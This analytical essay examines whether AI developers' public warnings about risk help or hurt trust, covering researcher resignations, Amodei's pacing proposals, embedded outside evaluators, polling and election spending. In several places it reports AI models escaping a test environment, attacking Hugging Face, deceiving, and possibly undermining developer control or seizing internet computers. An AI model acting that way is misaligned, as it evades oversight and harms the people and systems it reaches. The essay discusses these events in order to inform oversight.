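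He had been at Anthropic for only four months. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested, and so had nothing "to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but a successful campaign against the AI race would probably reduce their value.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what competition would do later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners." He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. His resignation is evidence of what one researcher believed about the companies' incentives, but not evidence that Anthropic had broken a rule or hidden an accident.

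His colleagues' replies were more specific. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend.) Hubinger added that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, two of the company's safety researchers, also backed Coxon, and Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate."

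Hubinger's statement is remarkably candid for a senior employee, and he made it while continuing to work at the company. Critics like Coxon object to that combination. Hubinger could answer that the lack of a plan is a good reason for people like him to stay and write one. That answer justifies his staying better than it justifies the company's decision to keep training more capable models before the plan exists.

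### Saying less in public than in private

In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the London AI company Conjecture, had accused many people in AI safety of being much less open than this. In their essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, they described a line of reasoning that they said they kept hearing in private:

1. It would be good if progress towards human-level AI stopped, but that is not feasible.
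2. I will therefore argue for something more modest that is feasible.
3. If I say what I really want, people will think me extreme and ignore my modest proposal too.
4. I will therefore be tactical about what I say, while avoiding outright lies.

Leahy and Alfour called this lying, because the speaker can predict that listeners will believe something false. They also thought it was bad strategy, because politicians who hear only modest proposals from experts will assume that is all the experts want. Anyone who openly asks for a halt then looks more eccentric than he is and has a harder time persuading others to join him.

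By Sissela Bok's definition, a person who says nothing false has not lied. *On lies and liars*, a follow-up by one of the two writers, complains about readers who made this objection. One argued that witnesses swear to tell "the whole truth" as well as the truth because leaving something out is not a lie. That reader may have been right about the word "lie", but experts who leave things out still mislead politicians.

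Insiders can reply that they would lose influence if they were blunt. An official who is willing to discuss compulsory testing may stop listening to a researcher who wants to close the industry, and the public would then get neither a halt nor the tests. Many insiders are also unsure whether a halt would help. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent, and cannot tell whether a halt would lower it, is not hiding a wish for one when she asks for testing.

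Uncertainty is a good defence for people who state it, as Hubinger did by giving a number. Experts who say they stay quiet to keep their influence have a weaker defence, because they admit they are holding something back and outsiders can't check what their silence achieved. They also assume they have to choose between keeping influence and speaking openly, though a doctor can support a modest tax on cigarettes and say in the same interview that she would prefer a ban.

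### When disclosure makes advice worse

Openness can also have a bad effect on the person being open. The economist George Loewenstein and his colleagues Daylian Cain and Don Moore showed this in an experiment with jars of coins, published in 2005 as *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

The researchers made some participants estimators and others advisers. The estimators guessed how much money was in each jar and earned more for accurate guesses, but they saw the jars only briefly and from a distance. The advisers could examine the jars closely and then sent the estimators a suggested figure. Some advisers earned more when their estimator was accurate. The rest had a conflict of interest, because they earned more when their estimator guessed too high. The researchers told only some of the estimators about this conflict.

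Advisers with an incentive to be accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Those with a hidden conflict of interest suggested about $20, and those whose estimators knew of the conflict suggested about $24. The estimators who knew trusted the advice less and subtracted about $2.70 more from it than those who did not know, but disclosure had led the advisers to add $4. The estimators who were told of the conflict therefore guessed higher and earned less money than those who were not, while their advisers earned more.

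The researchers suggested two causes. An adviser who expects the listener to discount his advice may exaggerate to compensate. He may also feel free to pursue his own interest because the listener has had fair warning, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found support for both causes in a later paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

Only part of this applies to AI companies. The advisers disclosed that they had a reason to mislead, but a developer that publishes a failed test is disclosing a hazard. The advisers also dealt with strangers they would not meet again, while a developer has a reputation and faces journalists, regulators and courts. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on the managers who decide whether to release a model.

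Moral licensing is nevertheless a plausible danger for them. A manager who is uneasy about a fault may feel better once the system card describes it, and approve a launch she would otherwise have delayed. Readers of the card, like the estimators, know that the company wants to sell the model, but not how much to discount its conclusion that the remaining risk is low.

The 2011 paper also found that people discounted biased advice more adequately when they could compare it directly with unbiased advice. This suggests that an AI company's disclosures would be more useful alongside an assessment by someone with no stake in the company.

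### Why developers say they should not stop alone

The comparison with the driver leaves out the other companies. A driver who stays at home makes the street safer, but if Anthropic stopped training models, OpenAI, Google and Chinese developers would presumably continue, and Anthropic would lose its influence over how they do it.

Dario Amodei sets out this reply most fully in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from November 2026. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and that a careful company can make the total risk lower than it would be without that company. In what he calls a "Race to the Top," careful practices attract good researchers, and rivals then copy the practices to compete for staff. Amodei says that when candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned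 down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

He concludes that a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable." He repeats the two reasons he gave CBS, lost benefits and authoritarian rivals, and adds that he believes AI can be built safely. He says that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop."

This reply depends on whether, by staying in the race, Anthropic removes more risk than it adds. It removes risk by improving its rivals' practices and by holding a place that a less careful company would take, but it adds risk by making everyone move faster. Amodei acknowledges both effects, writing that leading the field gives Anthropic more power to improve other companies' practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." He thinks the company's record supports the strategy, but nobody has measured either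 effect.

Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who praised Anthropic's August risk report, thinks *a* may well be larger. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he points out that Amodei admits the Race to the Top also works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead, so Anthropic could keep much of its good influence from second place. Anthropic's founders also added a competitor to the race they feared. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate* recalls that they left OpenAI after a dispute in 2021, saying they wanted to put safety first, and that the company later turned towards selling models to customers such as Amazon and the military.

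Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every country and company joined it, a question that Leahy and Alfour would recognise. If he would, his only objection is that a pause is hard to arrange, and he should say that he would support one that included everybody. If he would not, the argument about authoritarian rivals is not his real reason, and his case depends on the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this belief without explaining it, and doubts that Amodei would realise in time if it were false. The promise to stop is also less reassuring from a company that in February dropped its formal pledge to pause.

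A company building risky AI might say that if it stopped, a more reckless one would take its place. That could be true, but the company is a poor judge of it because it wants to keep building. The argument is much stronger if the company lets outsiders inspect it and helps arrange for all developers to slow down together.

### Proposals to slow down together

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, after OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment. According to Lichtenberg, the signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The request fits their reply to the driver argument, since a government can slow every American company at once, but the letter does not bind their employers.

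The wording also shows how a joint statement can end up milder than its supporters' beliefs. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes a commenter who objects to the letter's talk of realising "AI's potential." The commenter's main reason for slowing down was to avoid outcomes that would "kill a lot of people." Leahy and Alfour would probably call the milder wording cowardice, but supporters of a compromise text can publish their blunter reasons beside it, as this commenter did.

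On September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown him how a group of AI agents could behave. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

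Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Studying the dangers on the models of that time, he wrote, was like studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria." Current models do deceive and attack, so researchers could learn a lot from them in an extra year or two. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the permanent, employee-like access that Amodei promised on CBS for Anthropic. They can also report incidents and examine how the company trains its models.
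2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. That step does not slow development by itself, but an agreement to slow down would be worth little if companies could break it without being noticed. Sam Altman replied that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk endorsed the call but thought research was unlikely to slow. He said companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not prevent accidents inside a laboratory, where the Hugging Face attack began.

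Others have proposed stricter arrangements. In one version of the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all of the developers pause if any model fails. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* prefers a legal limit on risk, enforced by independent assessors. It gives the example of requiring companies to incur less than a 1 per cent existential risk per month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would run a risk of 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11 per cent, which is roughly what Hubinger's estimate starts from for a whole decade. Even a rule that sounds strict could therefore permit substantial risk.

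### Whether the companies let the evaluators in

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence." But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cited two people who said that on October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

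Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, was also open to criticism. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, notes that Anthropic would pay for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who does other significant business with a laboratory should assess it. The relationship was public, but the experiments with the coin jars suggest that disclosing a conflict of interest does not fix it.

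On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had started receiving employee-like access. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

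Anthropic has therefore begun to do what Amodei promised, with one evaluator and some exclusions. Its other evaluators have much weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, still needs approval to publish.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors and set narrower terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of one particular kind. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) compares to contract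 work.

Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, and OpenAI may not ask Apollo to redact them merely because they are unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but it makes an employee's warning less useful when the company would prefer not to confirm it.

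Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's original promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak knew how such investigations worked, but he may have a grievance because OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety staff. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

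By the end of November, OpenAI had let outsiders in for limited periods and purposes, but had not given them permanent, employee-like access. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, but judged that it did not meet Altman's commitment. He thinks neither company has delivered the full promise, because both have intellectual property to hide.

The rest of Amodei's plan has made less progress. In his November essay, he welcomed a new US–Chinese hotline for reporting AI incidents and was still proposing limits on the speed of development as principles for a future law.

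## Do developers' warnings cause the public's distrust?

Baker blamed Amodei's warnings for part of the backlash against AI, and Amodei denied that such warnings were its main cause. Both could be right if, for example, the warnings caused a fifth of the hostility and other things caused the rest. The useful question is how hostile the public would be today if the industry's leaders had talked publicly about medicine instead of their fears.

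If warnings frighten people, worry should rise soon after the most prominent ones, and people who heard them should be more worried than similar people who did not. In an experiment, people randomly assigned to read a warning should be more worried, or less trusting, than people who read nothing. An experiment is the best evidence because people who follow AI news differ in many other ways from people who ignore it.

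Worry and distrust also need to be measured separately, since a patient can fear her illness and still trust the doctor who told her about it. Most polls on AI measure worry, and some that mention trust don't measure trust in companies. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that three-quarters of Americans trust AI only rarely or sometimes, but the question was how often people could trust the information that AI generates. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a reference might answer "hardly ever" without having any opinion about whether the company that made it is honest.

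### Concern jumped in 2023

The longest series comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited, more concerned, or equally both. Its latest survey covered 3,488 adults and had a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. For each survey, the table shows the share who were more concerned than excited and some of the main events since the previous survey.

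| Survey dates | All adults | Under 30 | Events since the previous survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 1–7, 2021 | 37% | 31% | |
| December 12–18, 2022 | 38% | 29% | OpenAI launches ChatGPT (November) |
| July 31–August 6, 2023 | 52% | 42% | Open letter calling for a moratorium (March); joint statement on extinction (May) |
| August 12–18, 2024 | 51% | 39% | Employees' "right to warn" letter (June) |
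| June 9–15, 2025 | 50% | 47% | Amodei's forecast about office jobs (May) |
| June 22–28, 2026 | 52% | 55% | Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January); Anthropic withholds Mythos (April) |

Almost the whole rise came between December 2022 and August 2023, when the two most famous collective warnings were published, as Baker's theory predicts. But Pew carried out the December survey only about two weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so most Americans also got to know chatbots during those eight months. The two surveys are not enough to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the product.

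Suppose half of American adults had heard the warnings by August 2023. For the warnings alone to raise the national figure by 14 points, they would have had to change the answers of 28 in every 100 people who heard them. That is a lot to expect from an open letter and a one-sentence statement, though repeated news coverage could have added to their effect.

After August 2023, the theory fits the figures less well. The warnings became more frequent and more specific, but overall concern stayed between 50 and 52 per cent. Baker could reply that Pew's question doesn't measure changes in intensity, since a person who moves from mild unease to dread would give the same answer both times.

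Other pollsters have found that attitudes to AI have worsened recently. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on surveys conducted with Bentley University, reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,397 adults in March 2026 and found that 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44 per cent in April 2025. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) reports that the share of respondents who do not trust AI at all rose from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 36 per cent in May 2026.

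Gallup's figures are hard to reconcile with a simple version of either man's account. Attitudes improved for two years while executives kept warning about extinction, which should not have happened if such warnings steadily frighten people. But a decades-old distrust of companies doesn't easily explain why attitudes improved until 2025 and then suddenly worsened. Something more recent must have contributed, and the forecasts of mass job losses are one possibility.

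### Young adults and the forecast about jobs

Overall concern in Pew's surveys has held steady, but age groups have moved in opposite directions. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent in 2026, while concern among adults under 30 rose from 42 to 55 per cent. People of all ages could hear the same warnings about extinction, so those warnings alone are unlikely to explain why concern fell in one group and rose in the other.

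Warnings about jobs fit the pattern better, because Amodei's forecast was about entry-level work. McClain and Park report that 73 per cent of adults under 30 expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61 per cent in 2024. Gallup asked about the next ten years and found a similar rise, from 62 to 75 per cent, in a single year. Over the same year, the share of young adults who did not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly rose from 29 to 41 per cent. In another Gallup survey, described in Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), the share of Generation Z who feel excited about AI fell from 36 to 22 per cent in a year.

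These figures are the best polling evidence for Baker's view. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) concludes that predictions of a job-loss "bloodbath" are "clearly influencing the bad vibes." They may be, but half of the recent increase came too early for Amodei's forecast to explain much of it. Concern among adults under 30 had already risen from 39 to 47 per cent by mid-June 2025, only weeks after he made the forecast.

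Young people may also be reacting to the job market itself. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) reports that 27 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 34 believe an employer has replaced them, or someone they know, with AI. Axios adds that research suggests the real share is smaller. If so, many respondents are mistaken about why somebody lost a job, and may have got the idea from an executive's forecast, a headline or an employer who preferred to blame AI for the cuts.

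Quinnipiac's results also suggest that people learn much of this from others. Seventy per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but 69 per cent of those with jobs were not so concerned, or not concerned at all, that it would make their own job obsolete. People who expect AI to reduce jobs nationally but not to take their own have probably read or heard about the risk. Their source may not have been an AI executive, since economists, journalists and politicians discuss the subject too. The share of workers concerned about their own jobs also rose from 21 to 30 per cent in under a year.

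### Different reactions to the same warnings

Pollsters rarely ask people whether they have heard a particular warning. The nearest substitute in the Quinnipiac survey is a question about how much people feel they know about AI, if we assume that those who know more have also heard more from its developers. Half of those who said they knew a great deal were very concerned, compared with 31 per cent of those who said they knew hardly anything.

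This is weaker support for Baker than it first appears, because the knowledgeable group was also more likely to be very excited, by 12 per cent to 3. People who follow a subject closely tend to have stronger feelings about it in both directions. When the "somewhat concerned" are included, the gap shrinks to 79 against 70 per cent, and the middle group, who claimed some knowledge or a good amount, were the most likely to be concerned, at 83 per cent.

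People with much the same access to the warnings also react differently depending on their politics and income. Quinnipiac found that 49 per cent of Democrats but only 28 per cent of Republicans were very concerned about AI. In Axios and Harris Poll's annual survey of company reputations, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). Between those two surveys, the Trump administration took office and sided with the industry on regulation. A general fear of AI would not explain why the gap between the parties widened.

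Quinnipiac University (2025) found that 60 per cent of people in households earning more than $200,000 a year expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, while 59 per cent of those in households earning less than $50,000 expected more harm than good. The richer group had probably heard at least as much about the dangers, but it may have had more to gain from AI, through investments or well-paid work, and less to fear from losing a job.

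Comparisons with other countries suggest that hearing the warnings is not enough to make people afraid. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed than in the United States. News organisations around the world covered the 2023 statement on extinction, so people in those countries could have heard it too. But nobody has measured how much they did hear, and an American executive's forecast about American jobs would naturally alarm Americans most. Countries also differ in how well they protect workers and how much people trust their governments. The comparison therefore does not rule out that the warnings had some effect in the United States, where people may have had more reason to act on them.

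### The reasons people give

For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults answered questions aloud between March 23 and April 3, and the firm sorted the recordings by theme. The most common worries were a lack of regulation, job losses, and misinformation and deepfakes, not extinction. Only a few people, who had evidently absorbed some of the developers' warnings, remarked without prompting that even the builders of AI did not seem to feel in control of it.

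The fieldwork ended before Anthropic announced Mythos, before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and before Jacob Coxon resigned, so fear of catastrophe may be more common now. People also cannot always identify the causes of their own opinions. Someone who cites job losses may have first heard of the danger from Amodei.

Quinnipiac found that 65 per cent of Americans opposed having a data centre built in their community, while 24 per cent supported it. It gave the opponents a list of three reasons, and 72 per cent chose electricity costs, 64 per cent water use and 41 per cent noise. These answers suggest that most of the opposition would exist even if nobody had mentioned extinction. But the list did not include distrust of AI companies or fear of AI itself, so the survey could not measure how many people oppose data centres for those reasons.

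Amodei's own explanation is that ordinary people have been suspicious of companies and governments for decades, and NBC News (2026) offers some support for it. In its survey of 1,000 registered voters from February 27 to March 3, 26 per cent felt positive about AI, 46 per cent felt negative and 27 per cent were neutral. 57 per cent said that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, and 34 per cent said the reverse.

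The same pollsters asked whether the country's economic and political systems are stacked against people like the respondent, and 59 per cent agreed. That compares with 57 per cent in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared, and 34 per cent in 2002. Americans were therefore already suspicious of powerful institutions before ChatGPT. The share has not risen steadily, though (it was 43 per cent in early 2017), and NBC did not report whether the people who think the systems are stacked against them are the same people who dislike AI. Amodei's explanation would be much weaker if they are not.

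Technology companies had also damaged their own reputations. Stewart and Tanner (2026), in *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z's trust in AI*, describe the backlash among young people as continuing a ten-year decline in their trust in technology and social media firms. They think labour, copyright and environmental protections would restore trust better than publicity. Their account competes with Baker's, because a person who felt misled by Facebook would have reason to distrust even an AI company's first optimistic advertisement.

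### Trust in the executives

If warnings made people distrust whoever gives them, Amodei should be less trusted than executives who sound more hopeful. An August 2026 CNBC survey of Americans aged 18 to 34 seems at first to support this. TechSpot reports that 24 per cent trusted Amodei to expand the use of AI responsibly, compared with 31 per cent for Sam Altman and 29 per cent for Mark Zuckerberg.

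The rest of the ranking does not follow the pattern. Elon Musk, who has called AI more dangerous than nuclear warheads, scored 30 per cent. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who complains about the "doomer narrative," scored lower, and Sundar Pichai of Google, who is not known for alarming forecasts, scored 26 per cent. Altman himself had warned of human extinction. Fame may explain some of the differences, since people who have never heard of an executive are unlikely to say they trust him. Slingshot found that most people did not know enough about AI companies to tell them apart.

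More than two-thirds of the young adults distrusted each of the seven executives whom Common Dreams (2026) listed, whether the executives warned or reassured. Zuckerberg had just published a 6,500-word manifesto that rejected predictions of mass unemployment and promised "personal superintelligence for everyone." Russell Brandom of TechCrunch wrote that "the fact that Zuckerberg isn't worried makes me more worried." One journalist's reaction is weak evidence about the public, but it illustrates how a reassuring message can fail when readers distrust its author.

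Anthropic has a better reputation than its chief executive's score suggests. It ranked fifteenth of 100 companies in the Axios Harris survey. When Slingshot described the company's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, respondents in both parties praised it. The description was favourable to Anthropic, and respondents may have been judging the policy rather than the company. Still, a company that warns about AI can keep a good reputation, though these respondents were praising something it had done.

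### What an experiment would have to measure

In experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, headlines about extinction made readers rate AI as more capable of existential harm, which shows that warnings can increase worry. But Hoes and Gilardi asked about the risks and benefits of AI, not about trust in its developers, and their participants read news headlines rather than an executive's own words. They measured worry straight after the reading, and nobody knows whether the increase lasts a week or grows with repetition, so it cannot be converted into a change in Pew's figures.

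Slingshot addressed the dispute more directly. It read people a forecast about office jobs almost identical to Amodei's, attributed it to an unnamed AI executive, and asked how it made them feel about AI. Forty-eight per cent expressed fear or firm opposition to AI replacing jobs. But there was no comparison group that didn't hear the forecast, and some of the 48 per cent would have expressed the same fear if asked only about jobs.

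A better experiment would randomly assign people to four groups. The first would read the jobs forecast under an AI executive's name, and the second would read the same forecast under an economist's name. The third would read an executive's account of medical benefits, and the fourth would read nothing. Researchers would then ask everyone how worried they were, whether they trusted AI companies, and whether they would accept a data centre nearby.

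The comparison between the executive and the economist matters most for Baker's complaint. If both versions alarm people equally, Amodei's silence would achieve little as long as economists and journalists kept discussing the subject. If the executive's version alarms people much more, his position as an insider is adding to the alarm. The group that read about medicine would test Baker's remedy.

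Such a study would need about 1,600 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference between them on a question where opinion is evenly split. Researchers would also have to question the participants again some weeks later to find out whether the effect had lasted.

For now, the polls support a modest version of Baker's claim. Warnings about jobs have probably made some people, especially young adults, more hostile to AI. The polls give much less support to the idea that talk of extinction produced the backlash, and opposition to data centres has obvious local causes.

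### Advertising in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas

The industry began trying to change people's minds before it had better evidence. In August 2026 the committee that runs Republican Senate campaigns put Baker's advice into practice in a memo urging the companies behind data centres in Ohio to "fix how Ohioans see them." Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate, was attacking the Republican senator Jon Husted for supporting the data centres.

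Build American AI, a pro-industry group, began a television campaign the following month. Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026), which carries an analysis by the news site DeSmog, reports that the group ordered at least $2.5 million of advertising in Ohio, $1.5 million in Wisconsin and $1.1 million in Kansas between September 7 and October 24. A spokesman confirmed a total of more than $5 million.

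The Ohio advertisements did not endorse a candidate. In one, the group said that people who hear about data centres picture computers, but "we see something different: electricians, engineers, manufacturers." It credited the centres with more than $40 billion of investment in the state and over 95,000 jobs.

That argument may have appealed mostly to people who already agreed. In Quinnipiac's survey, 77 per cent of those who would welcome a data centre gave job creation as a reason. Opponents were concerned about electricity and water. A viewer cannot learn from an advertisement about electricians whether her electricity bill will go up. A company could address that concern better by agreeing to pay for the extra power.

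Nobody has published a comparison of how opinion changed among people who saw the advertising campaign and similar people who did not. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that more than 60 per cent of Americans opposed building AI facilities in their area, but Common Dreams reported this in August, before the campaign began, so it cannot measure the campaign's effect. A New York Times poll put opposition in Ohio at 63 per cent, but without an earlier figure for comparison, it cannot show whether opinion changed.

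Brown defeated Husted in November. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Brown had drawn on voters' unease about data centres, and that Rebecca Cooke won in Wisconsin with the same approach. The $5 million of advertising did not make the subject safe for Republicans, but the results don't rule out an effect, because Democrats did well almost everywhere and the advertisements may have softened some voters' opinions without changing their votes.

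### The money on both sides

Build American AI has close links to Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that favours light federal regulation. Leading the Future had raised about $126 million by the end of October, according to Truthdig. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million, its founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each.

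Anthropic has financed the other side. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more government oversight of AI, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic says its warnings are a matter of honesty, but it was also paying for a political campaign for the rules it wants. This does not make the warnings false, but anyone who treats Brockman's donations as self-interested should view Anthropic's the same way.

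We can't use much of the spending to judge whether cheerful messages about AI work, because the advertisements were about other things. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes one of Leading the Future's first advertisements, for the Texas Republican Chris Gober. The advertisement called him a "Trump conservative" who would promote American technology investment and beat China, and never mentioned AI directly. The network's strategists may have doubted that praising AI would win votes.

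The network's most famous target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the state's law on frontier AI and was running for Congress. Weigel (2025) reported in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that the attack at first helped Bores by letting him campaign as the industry's enemy. The network spent about $8 million against him, and Public First's side spent about $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June by roughly four points. The result does not show that voters had come to like AI, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had the backing of the state's governor and of a committee supported by Michael Bloomberg that spent $10 million, according to the newsletter HR NEWS (2026).

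The victory had drawbacks beyond the money spent. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Both networks then largely stopped directly supporting candidates in the general election.

### What the November elections showed

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. Ten of Public First's 17 won. Leading the Future had the higher win rate, but it had put a lot of its money behind candidates in safe seats. Several of those it backed in riskier races lost, including Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina on whom it spent more than $4 million. Its winning candidates did not always share its views. Byron Donalds, whom it supported with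 over $2 million in the race for governor of Florida, came out in favour of state regulation.

Votes and exit polls on AI itself are better evidence of public opinion. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites exit polling in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. However, people asked directly about an issue tend to exaggerate how much it influenced their vote.

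The exit poll is not strictly comparable with NBC's March survey, in which 57 per cent thought the risks outweighed the benefits, because the wording and the respondents were different. If opinion did worsen in those eight months, the industry's advertising failed to prevent it. But the same months included the attack on Hugging Face, other hacks that used AI, and several prominent warnings, so some of the change would be a response to things that AI systems had done. More optimistic statements from executives could not have prevented that response, and Amodei could not attribute the whole change to old suspicions.

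The clearest sign that the warnings hurt the industry politically came from Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator who won re-election in Georgia. In his victory speech he mocked "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that their own creation could cause human extinction. Some of Slingshot's respondents had noticed the same contradiction when they heard Musk's words about nuclear warheads, and a majority did not trust him to manage the risk. If the executives had never mentioned extinction, Ossoff could not have made this attack, but Brown could still have campaigned against data centres in Ohio.

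## Does candour raise or lower trust?

Amodei and Baker made predictions about different things. Amodei wrote that honesty is "no worse" than silence as a way of winning the public's trust. Baker worried about whether Americans would accept AI, especially the data centres it needs. A homeowner might vote against a data centre because she believes everything the company tells her about it, while a neighbour who distrusts the company might still use its chatbot every day.

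An experiment on candour has to measure both people's willingness to accept the product and their trust in the speaker. Researchers have measured both for vaccines and nuclear power, and one has sometimes risen while the other fell.

### Open and vague messages about vaccines

During the Covid-19 pandemic, health authorities had to decide how much to say about the drawbacks of the new vaccines. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested the options in experiments reported in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*. The experiments included more than 13,000 people, half of them Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Some participants read a vague message about a vaccine, while others read an open one that described either its good features or its bad ones.

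Openness about the vaccine's bad features made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing either, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. If people reacted to AI the same way, Amodei would be right about trust and Baker about acceptance.

Michael Bang Petersen, who led the research, thinks the trade-off favours openness. "Openness ensures long-term trust," SciTechDaily quotes him as saying, and authorities will need that trust for booster doses and the next health crisis. His experiments recorded how people reacted to a message, so the long-term benefit is a prediction. It is a reasonable prediction for a public body that will still exist in twenty years, but a company loses sales now and may run out of money before it sees the benefit.

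Mentioning a drawback does not always reduce acceptance. University of Oregon's *Options can lower vaccine hesitancy for COVID-19, other diseases* describes a survey about hypothetical vaccines in which some people learned how likely each side effect was. Seventy per cent of them said they would probably get vaccinated, compared with 54 per cent of the others. People who hear only that a vaccine can cause a fever may imagine it usually does.

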